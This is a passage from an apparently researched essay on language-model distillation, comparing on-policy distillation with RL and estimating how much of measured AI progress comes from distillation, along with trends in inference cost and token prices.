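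These methods usually train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation its training did not cover, and its later steps drift further from the teacher's. These errors can build up more in long answers.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token. The grade compares the two models' probabilities for the token x_t that the student chose:

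$$r_t = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(x_t)$$

If the student gives a token a 60% chance and the teacher gives it 3%, the grade is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0, and the update makes that token less likely. If both give it 95%, the grade is zero.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Distillation gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began a misleading line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the preceding text. GRPO would have given every token in the response the same negative advantage.

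A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the student solves a problem one time in twenty, the score provides about 0.29 bits on average, and if it never solves the problem, the score provides none. On-policy distillation grades every token, so a 9,000-token answer gets 9,000 grades. Most will be close to zero, since Akgül and colleagues found that a base model and its RL-trained version prefer different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those rates, the student still learns something specific at 90 to 360 positions.

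Grading also takes little compute. The teacher generates no text, so it can process the whole answer in parallel, and it can grade unfinished answers.

But some of the grades may be misleading. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a technical blog post about models that act as their own teachers, notes that a large gap in probability may reflect only a difference in style. Checking the final answer avoids this bias.

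It is also unclear how much it matters which model writes the answers. The formula above, called reverse KL divergence, penalises a student for writing things the teacher would not. The alternative, forward KL, penalises it for giving too little probability to things the teacher would write. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that vary the writer and the formula separately. Reverse KL worked better on the student's own text, while forward KL worked well on either model's text.

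### What makes a good set of solutions

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, each used only about 1,000 hand-picked difficult problems, which raised the possibility that a few good examples were enough. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) compared its own data with both sets by fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each. The OpenThoughts data gave better results on mathematics, code and science, and performance rose strongly as the number of examples increased from 316 to 31,600.

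They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes such data good. In each, they changed one choice, generated 31,600 solutions, fine-tuned the model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests.

| Choice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Source of code questions | 38.8 with the best source, 21.6 with the worst |
| Number of code sources mixed | 41.3 with the best two, 36.4 with sixteen |
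| Solutions per science question, with the total held constant | 36.2 with sixteen each, 35.0 with one each |
| Removing maths solutions that a language model judged wrong | 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection |
| Teacher for maths questions | 44.2 with QwQ-32B, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1, 30.6 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus |

Choosing difficult questions, or questions that a language model answered at length, added another 4 to 6 points. The questions and the teacher mattered most, and checking the answers did not help. In the 2023 experiment with programming puzzles, by contrast, filtering out wrong solutions more than doubled the gain. A model may still learn useful steps from a long solution whose final answer is wrong.

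QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

Guha and colleagues then generated 1.2 million examples with the best settings. The model they trained on these scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.7% for the model trained on their previous set of about a million. Both used plain fine-tuning, so the extra 15 points came almost entirely from better questions and a different teacher. This supports Millidge's view that much of the recent progress has come from better data.

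Adding more data of the same kind raises scores slowly. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 of these problems and reached 60% on AIME 2024. It estimates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. That is about 14 points for each tenfold increase in data, close to the 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute on OpenAI's o3 chart.

### Distillation and RL from the same starting model

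Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL, starting from an 8-billion-weight model that had already learned from a teacher's solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

RL and on-policy distillation did not use equal compute, but the table allows a rough comparison. If RL improved steadily, it would have scored between 55.0% and 67.6% on AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation would lead by 7 to 19 points at that compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

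Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in a simpler form. Starting from its 60% model, on-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps, using about 1.7 × 10^20 arithmetic operations for the student and teacher together. Training the student on another 1.6 million written solutions would take 1.5 × 10^21 operations, and having the teacher write them would take another 3.4 × 10^21. On-policy distillation therefore takes about one-ninth as much computation if the solutions already exist and about one-thirtieth as much if they do not.

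These ratios leave out the fine-tuning that brought the model to 60%. That stage and the teacher model's text generation together took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and including them reduces the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold. The comparison also relies on the estimate that 2 million problems would be enough.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. It came close to the teacher's performance even when it practised with 5,120 answers to a single problem. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that most of the compute in RL goes to finding a strategy, and that teaching the strategy afterwards takes little compute.

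Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, provide the comparison of distillation and RL with the most closely matched training lengths. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, with RL on school and competition mathematics. They then used each RL-trained model to teach a copy of its starting model on the same problems, for at most the 580 updates that the RL runs took. At all five sizes, the student's best score was within 0.5 points of the RL result. The comparison slightly favours distillation because it uses the best checkpoint of each student but the last checkpoint of each RL run.

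A larger teacher did not reliably help. The smallest student scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-weight teacher and 37.7% with a 14-billion-weight one. Thinking Machines Lab also found that Qwen3-8B was a slightly better teacher for its 8-billion-weight student than Qwen3-32B. Teacher size therefore may not explain why distillation beat RL by 7 points in Alibaba's comparison. Alibaba may have tuned its RL baseline less carefully, or the teacher may have learned from problems that the RL run did not include.

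Distillation may help most as preparation for RL. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-8B in three different ways, then gave each version the same RL training. They averaged the scores on eight text benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

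On-policy distillation barely changed the score at first but added 7 points to the final result. Before RL, the student solved 80% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, with or without distillation. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's while keeping alternatives open. Fine-tuning made the student much more certain of its choices at key points in its reasoning, which left fewer alternatives for RL to select from.

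On AIME 2024, the distilled model scored 10 points higher than the one that went straight into RL. At the rate of improvement in OpenAI's o3 chart, a gain of that size would otherwise take about 4.6 times as much RL compute. This estimate doesn't subtract the compute used for distillation. In a second experiment, with models that also process images, the average advantage from distillation was only 1.3 points.

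In the image experiment, forward KL scored slightly lower than reverse KL before RL (60.2 against 60.7) but higher afterwards (64.9 against 63.0). A developer who compared the two before RL would therefore choose reverse KL, which scores lower after RL.

### Counting the teacher

The saving from distillation depends on how much of the teacher's compute each student has to pay for. If training a student takes S units, training its teacher takes T, n students share the teacher, and reaching the same score without a teacher takes D, then:

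$$\text{saving} = \frac{D}{S + T/n}$$

Suppose the student takes 1 unit and the teacher 100, and training the student without a teacher would also take 100.

| Teacher | Compute per student | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Built for one student | 101 | None |
| Shared by 10 students | 11 | 9× |
| Shared by 100 students | 2 | 50× |
| Already exists, at no charge | 1 | 100× |

The last row applies to a group that downloads an open model to use as its teacher. Alibaba used two larger Qwen 3 models to teach six smaller ones, and it could reasonably count the teachers as free because it was releasing them anyway. A developer trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to pay the full cost of its own RL.

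Thinking Machines Lab's 50- to 100-fold saving belongs in the first row, because the teacher came from the same RL run that distillation was compared with. RL plus distillation takes 1% to 2% more compute than RL alone and produces a second model that is no better. The experiment is good evidence about where RL's compute goes, but a developer could not use it to save compute.

*RLiD* (2026), a study of agents that choose actions from a menu, reports the compute used by both teacher and student. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, students trained with RL alone needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours. Students that first copied a teacher's choices needed 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours of RL and solved nearly every game. The teacher's own RL took 8 GPU-hours, so including it reduces the saving for a single student from about fivefold to between 1.1 and 1.4 times. On a number puzzle, the teacher and student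 together took 8.4 GPU-hours, compared with 2.7 for RL alone, but the student scored 70% instead of 58%. These figures exclude the compute for the copying stage. The teachers also came from a newer model family, so some of the benefit comes from better pre-training.

The teacher's compute during distillation also matters. A developer can reuse the teacher's written solutions for any number of students, but in on-policy distillation the teacher has to grade each student's answers separately. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, grading took about half of the compute for on-policy distillation. The method still used a ninth of the compute of fine-tuning on written solutions, even without counting the compute to write them, so sharing the solutions among more students would not close the gap.

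Bao and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed to train a teacher by running RL only on the smallest model and using it to teach the larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter student improved from roughly 72% to 77.7%, although its teacher scored only 39.8%. Learning from a teacher of its own size took the student to 87.3%, a gain of about 15 points, compared with about 6 from the small teacher.

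Yearly rates of catch-up progress that include distilled models, such as Scher's, count only the student's compute and so treat every teacher as free.

### Where distilled models fall short

**Unfamiliar tasks.** Training raised the OpenThoughts model's average score across twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3. But its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

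Cheng and colleagues, whose RL runs on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B had mixed results outside mathematics, also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many, although it beat its RL-trained versions on GPQA Diamond. They theorize that fine-tuning strengthens only the methods that appear in the teacher's solutions, while RL strengthens every method that leads to a right answer. But the RL runs were also far larger, generating and training on about 1.6 million solutions, while fine-tuning processed about 60,000.

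On long tasks, on-policy distillation should reduce the build-up of errors, because the student model is trained to recover from its own mistakes. However, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures, calls the standard token-by-token grading "surprisingly brittle" on such tasks. Long answers also make the method compute-intensive, since the student has to generate them. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), the budget for 60 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model was up to a week on eight GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours.

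Longer training can also make the student worse. Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's grades "unhackable" because a high grade always means the teacher would probably have written the same thing. Bao and colleagues found that whenever a student's test score fell late in training, its grades kept rising, so a student can become more like its teacher while solving fewer problems.

**Factual knowledge.** Fine-tuning on a teacher's text can give the student the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. In on-policy distillation with reverse KL, the teacher scores only text the student generates, so training cannot reinforce a fact the student never produces.

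Thinking Machines Lab worked around this limit when it trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Fine-tuning on the documents alone raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of documents and ordinary chat gave scores of 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised them to 41% and 83%. The original model had not been trained on the documents, so the new facts came from fine-tuning, and distillation mostly restored skills lost in fine-tuning.

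**The base model.** *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that successful distillation requires a student and teacher that reason in similar ways, and a teacher with abilities the student lacks. Cheng and colleagues similarly attribute Gemma's larger losses to a mismatch with its teacher, a Qwen model.

The student's score also depends heavily on its size. With the same 14-billion-weight teacher, Bao and colleagues' students scored from 37.7% for the smallest to 87.3% for the largest. They fitted a formula to their 25 teacher-student pairs and five more pairs whose teachers were themselves distilled. The formula treats any teacher larger than its student as if it were the student's size. With the teacher unchanged, doubling the student's size cuts its error rate by about 19%. Halving the teacher's error rate nearly halves the student's. If two teachers have the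 same score, neither is larger than the student, and one is twice as large as the other, the larger one's student makes about 21% more errors. These numbers come from one model family and two sets of mathematics problems, with one training run per pair.

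## Whether distillation raises the best attainable performance

All the compute savings in the distillation experiments depend on someone having already trained a stronger model. This is the main reason to count distillation as catch-up progress. It cuts the compute needed to match an existing model, but offers no obvious way to build a better one.

In his February post for Epoch AI, Ho describes this using the curve that relates training compute to capability. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher one with the same compute. Distillation shifts the curve only up to the capability of the best teacher. Suppose ordinary training with compute C produces capability g(C), the developer's largest run so far used C_max, and distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of k. The student's capability is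 then:

$$g_{\text{student}}(C) = \min\big(g(kC),\; g(C_{\max})\big)$$

If k is 10, a student trained with a tenth of C_max matches the largest model, but training it with all of C_max would make it no better. The usual calculation of effective compute would still multiply the developer's compute by ten. Ho accepts that this calculation breaks down somewhat for distilled models.

The Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions fit this formula. According to Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while its students scored from 28.9% (1.5 billion weights) to 72.6% (32 billion). Adding the roughly 8 points that DeepScaleR's further RL gained in the re-tests would still leave the smallest student below half of R1's score.

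### Students that pass their teachers

The formula doesn't apply when the student starts out better than its teacher or keeps training after copying it. Bao and colleagues' largest student finished far ahead of its small teacher, although it had also started ahead. Dong and colleagues' student gained more from RL after distillation than it did without distillation.

Distillation can give RL a better starting point. A student that has learned the right method from a teacher may solve a hard problem often enough for RL to improve it further, and could then surpass the teacher. But some model has to know the method first, and for a developer at the frontier, that has to be one of its own models, or several with different strengths.

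Microsoft AI trained three specialist teachers for MAI-Thinking-1, one on science, mathematics and programming contests, one on software engineering and tool use, and one on helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three and finished with a short RL stage. The merged model has a combination of skills that no single teacher had. But its reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse during the final RL stage unless the developers kept some mathematics and coding problems in the mix.

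### Carrying RL progress to a new base model

Self-distillation can raise the best attainable score when the student has a better base model than its teacher, because the student inherits the teacher's skills and has more room to improve. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, a student built on its teacher's base model only matched the teacher. A company that trains a better base model would normally have to repeat its RL from the beginning, but Microsoft AI fine-tuned each newer base model on rollouts saved from earlier RL and continued RL from there.

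Microsoft AI ran extensive experiments on how to choose the saved rollouts.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of traces | About a million were enough to match the teacher. Many more added little and risked narrowing the model's answers, which leaves RL less to explore |
| Stage of training they come from | A range of strong, late checkpoints worked best. Very early traces lowered performance, and many RL steps were needed to recover |
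| Final checkpoint only | Weaker results after RL resumed |
| Correct traces only, or all traces | Similar results |
| More problems, or more traces per problem | More problems, for the same number of tokens |
| Random or selective sampling | Random sampling beat several selection rules, including choosing the shortest traces |

The developers also used a high dropout rate, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This kept the model's answers varied and improved later RL, consistent with Dong and colleagues' results. A developer therefore has to judge a self-distillation recipe by the score after RL resumes, which takes far more compute to measure than the score beforehand.

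Changing the length limit caused one failure. When the traces came from runs with short limits, the new model lost some of its ability to handle long texts. Mixing in data from the last part of pre-training reduced the problem.

Distilling the traces takes much less compute than repeating the RL. Each update in Microsoft AI's runs used roughly 7,000 to 12,000 rollouts, so one pass over a million traces covers as many rollouts as 80 to 140 updates, while the full RL training took thousands of updates. The traces already exist, so the developer doesn't have to generate them either.

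Distillation probably does raise the best attainable performance, but only by a modest number of points. If a developer spent the same amount on RL for each of three successive base models, and distillation carried over all the progress, the third model would have three times as much RL behind it as one trained from scratch. At the slope of OpenAI's o3 chart, that would add about 7 points on AIME. Microsoft AI's published curve combines runs that differ too much to confirm an estimate like this.

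### Large teachers and freed compute

Companies can also train a model that is too large to sell widely and use it to teach a smaller one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. According to Ho, Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

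Distillation raises the quality of the models that customers can use, but the teacher remains the most capable model. The difference can be small. Ho reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although he notes that the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

A smaller student could in principle overtake its teacher because RL on it takes less compute. If a student has a fifth of its teacher's weights and each token takes a fifth of the compute, the developer can generate five times as many rollouts with the same compute, which would add about 11 points at the o3 slope. But by Bao and colleagues' formula, a model a fifth of the size makes about 1.6 times as many errors, which would lower a score of 75% to about 59%. On these rough numbers, the larger model would still score higher, and the smaller one's main benefit is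 that it costs less to run.

Distillation may also free compute for the largest runs. Suppose a company spends 20% of its compute on its best model and 10% on training smaller versions of it. If distillation cuts the 10% to 2%, the company can spend 28% on its best model, 1.4 times as much as before. That would add about 2 points at the o3 slope. These shares are invented, and the effect could be larger if models that take less compute to run also free compute that customers now use. But Ho says most of the companies' compute goes to experiments, which distilling a finished model does little to reduce.

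### Whether followers can keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leading companies' compute can compete with them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead, and he thinks companies with more compute are more likely to find new methods because they can test more of them.

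Copying methods and training on the leader's outputs count as an advantage only if they help the follower more than the leader. Ho expects little from copying methods because ideas spread in both directions. Training on outputs does favour the follower, and he estimates that it cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably by less than a factor of ten. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth of the tokens. Its pipeline also included improvements other than distillation, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation saves.

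He also points out that leading companies can keep their best models private, and that followers still need their own training environments and RL. Model size also matters, and he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough measure of followers' progress. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of capability, compared with three months in their October 2025 measurement. The average gap in score is 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so open models look further behind when the gap is measured in points than in months.

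The same data show why catch-up looks so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and gives it a score of 148.2. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 and took 6.6 × 10^25 operations by a speculative estimate. If the estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI and Google had released better models.

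We would expect a steady lag if followers mostly copy, because they cannot train on a model's outputs until they have access to it, and a new training run then takes time (Ho uses three months as an example). But the followers' smaller budgets also contribute to the lag, so we cannot infer from it how much of their performance comes from distillation.

### Accusations of copying, and a model trained without it

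American companies say Chinese labs owe a great deal to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

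The amounts are large enough to matter. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 per exchange, while DeepSeek's students needed only about 4 billion. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to only 1.5 billion tokens. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports a later Anthropic count of more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July 2026.

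Volume is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved, and the EconoTimes article notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". A Chinese expert quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) pointed out that companies throughout the industry use distillation.

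Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation's effect on performance is shrinking. He says developers mainly use another company's outputs early in post-training, to introduce reasoning behaviour or start work in a new subject. A long process of filtering and RL follows, and RL now contributes more to final performance than it used to. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which matches OpenThoughts' results with QwQ-32B and R1. OpenAI, however, thinks the influence extends further into post-training. Its February letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes pipelines that combine synthetic data with "reinforcement-style preference optimisation".

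Anthropic's countermeasures could help settle the dispute. EconoTimes reports that, by the company's early estimate, its safeguards cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. If followers depend heavily on Claude, their lag should grow over the next few model generations. If it does not, they may be relying on their own RL or may have switched to other teachers.

Microsoft AI trained MAI Thinking 1 without other companies' outputs, which provides another rough test. The company argues in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that a model that imitates another remains tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Gizmodo reads the policy partly as a sales pitch to businesses worried about the legal status of training data. MAI Thinking 1 scores 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 96.4% and 90.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. So a company can come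 fairly close to the best open models without third-party distillation, though it needs a lot of its own compute and data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation, because the two models also differ in size and pre-training.

### How much progress to discount

How much to discount for distillation depends on the measure of progress. Scher's median rate of 16 times a year comes from lines that include distilled models. If "several times" means a saving of 3 to 5 times, and the later models on a one-year line all benefited from it, the gain without distillation is about 3 to 5 times. Distillation would then account for 40% to 58% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

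That share is too high for longer periods, because switching to distillation reduces compute only once. A second distilled model gains nothing over the first unless the method or the teacher improves. Progress of 16-fold a year compounds to 256-fold over two years, and the same saving would account for only 20% to 29% of it. Ho notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find very fast progress. His own 2025 estimate for the frontier, which excluded them, was 6-fold a year. Reducing 16-fold to 6-fold would take a discount of 35%, although the two studies used different methods.

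A discount of a third to a half on a logarithmic scale therefore seems reasonable for yearly rates of progress that include distilled models. This rough judgement relies on Ho's tentative estimate, and it covers all training, not just post-training.

The discount for borrowed ability should not apply to DAPO and VAPO, whose gains came from RL on the same base model without a teacher. It should be close to 100% for a small model fine-tuned on R1's solutions, if all that model does is approach R1's score with less compute. Self-distillation needs no discount because the developer produced the teacher, but the teacher's RL compute should count toward the new model's total.

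## Records of tokens and prices for inference-time methods

Distillation mostly lets a company use less compute per answer to match performance it has already reached. Other advances also make answers cheaper, and testers record the combined effect in token counts and prices. These records are much more complete than those of RL compute, but prices also depend on hardware, competition and business strategy.

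### How each method uses compute

| Method | What runs for each question | Compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | One attempt with more tokens | Rises with the tokens | Rises with the tokens |
| Voting | N separate attempts, then the most common answer | N times | That of the longest attempt |
| Best-of-N | N attempts, each scored by a checker | N times, plus the checks | Slightly longer than voting |
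| Revision | N attempts in a row, each correcting the last | N times or more | N times |
| Guided search | Partial solutions, with a scoring model choosing which to continue | Depends on the number of branches | Longer, because each step waits for scores |
| Parallel agents | Several copies of the model that work at once and share results | The sum over all agents | Close to that of one agent |

Adaptive effort means choosing among these methods, or choosing how many tokens to spend, according to the question.

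Checking an answer can cost as much as producing it, as it did for the verifier in the 2023 survey. Checkers also make mistakes, which matter more on hard questions. Suppose a checker approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, an approved answer is right 79% of the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, an approved answer is right only 8% of the time, and choosing at random from a larger set of approved answers does not raise that percentage.

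Parallel agents mainly save time. Meta reports that Muse Spark scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in "Contemplating mode", in which several agents reason at once. Meta says this mode gives better results than a single agent in a comparable time, but does not report the total number of tokens.

### Matching the method to the question

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced compute-optimal allocation for inference in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. It means using a fixed budget in whatever way works best for each question. They tested it with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. For each level, they chose the best method on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

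Guided search needed a model that scores each step of a solution. To produce its training data, the language model finished a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score was the fraction of final answers that were right. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. If only one of eight succeeds after the next step, that step probably contains an error. A scoring model trained on a public set of human judgements worked badly, because even simple best-of-N found wrong answers that it scored highly.

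Easier problems generally benefited more from revision, because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems needed separate attempts or search, which try different approaches. Adjusting the method to a problem's difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute when the model used revision. With search, it came close to the same result at some budgets.

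The fourfold saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. If adaptive allocation replaces 64 attempts with 16, it saves 48 attempts per problem, but sorting each problem by difficulty took 2,048. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute, which Snell and colleagues left to later work.

They also compared extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. If a model reads X tokens in pre-training and handles Y tokens for its users, the larger model takes 14(X + Y) units of compute. The smaller model can match that total by using k times as much inference:

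$$X + kY = 14(X + Y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 14 + 13\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

This assumes that training and inference take the same compute per token, although training takes more. With ten times as many training tokens as user tokens, the smaller model can use 144 times as much inference on each question. With a tenth as many training tokens as user tokens, it can use only about 15 times as much. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference was often better when users would need few tokens. With heavier use, it was still better on easy problems, but the larger model did better on hard ones. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, however much was used.

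*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more dramatic results from the same approach. With the best strategy for each case, a 1-billion-weight model beat a 405-billion-weight model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-weight model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best strategy depended on the model, the scoring model and the problem's difficulty, so a developer has to retune it for each new combination. Both tests are also old enough for contamination to be a concern.

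### Why a solved problem gets cheaper

The price of answering a question is a product of three things:

$$\text{price} = \text{tokens} \times \text{provider's cost per token} \times \text{markup}$$

Post-training can reduce the number of tokens by teaching the model to reason more concisely, and it can lower the cost per token by distilling the model into a smaller one that does the same work. Cheaper chips and better serving software lower the cost per token without changing the model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Providers' markup over this cost changes with competition.

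Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example in which these factors moved in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. The cost fell only about threefold because each token cost nearly three times as much. Progress over this period was therefore about 5 times a year measured by price and about 25 times a year measured by tokens. GPT-5.2 may be a larger model, in which case greater compute per token offset some of the savings in tokens.

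Changes in markup can affect recorded prices just as much. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. The model was sold under the same name throughout, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the cut came from cheaper serving. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Epoch AI thinks a compute shortage is likely near, which would make the best models more expensive while smaller models kept improving.

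### Isolating the contribution of algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the lowest available token price at each date from April 2024 on. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

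The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price per year t for a fixed score. The fit includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With every model included, it fell nearly half as fast.

To remove the effect of markups, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models. Any company can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided the yearly fall in these prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices, and estimated that algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3 a year.

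This method removes the effects of hardware and much of the markup, but the remaining threefold annual rate combines shorter reasoning, smaller models, better serving software and better pre-training. It also counts distillation from closed models as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after removing hardware improvements. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, so the study supports the threefold annual rate less than it first appears to.

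The rate of price decline also depends on the score. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 per year for those in the lowest. In the range from 40% to 60%, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open models did not, which suggests that competition caused the drop. For SWE-bench Verified, there are only 21 prices, and the uncertainty range includes no progress.

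### Recent estimates of the fall in price

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, gives a faster rate of decline, 13-fold a year since 2023. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they follow the cheapest way to reach each score and count the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their most striking case, a 725-fold fall in less than 18 months. OpenAI's o3 reached 81.25% on GPQA Diamond at an average of $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for $0.0004.

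In Emberson and Roodman's data, costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter (about 75 times a year), and slow to 32% a quarter (about 5 times a year) two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. If so, much of the fastest progress in their data is a fall in markups. They also warn that developers may train models for these benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that the cost of producing a capability need not fall as fast as its price.

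*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of only its cheapest models, and finds that prices fell much more slowly. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate monthly changes in the price per token at a fixed level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7. Prices of individual models fell only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers gained because new models were better than older ones at a similar price.

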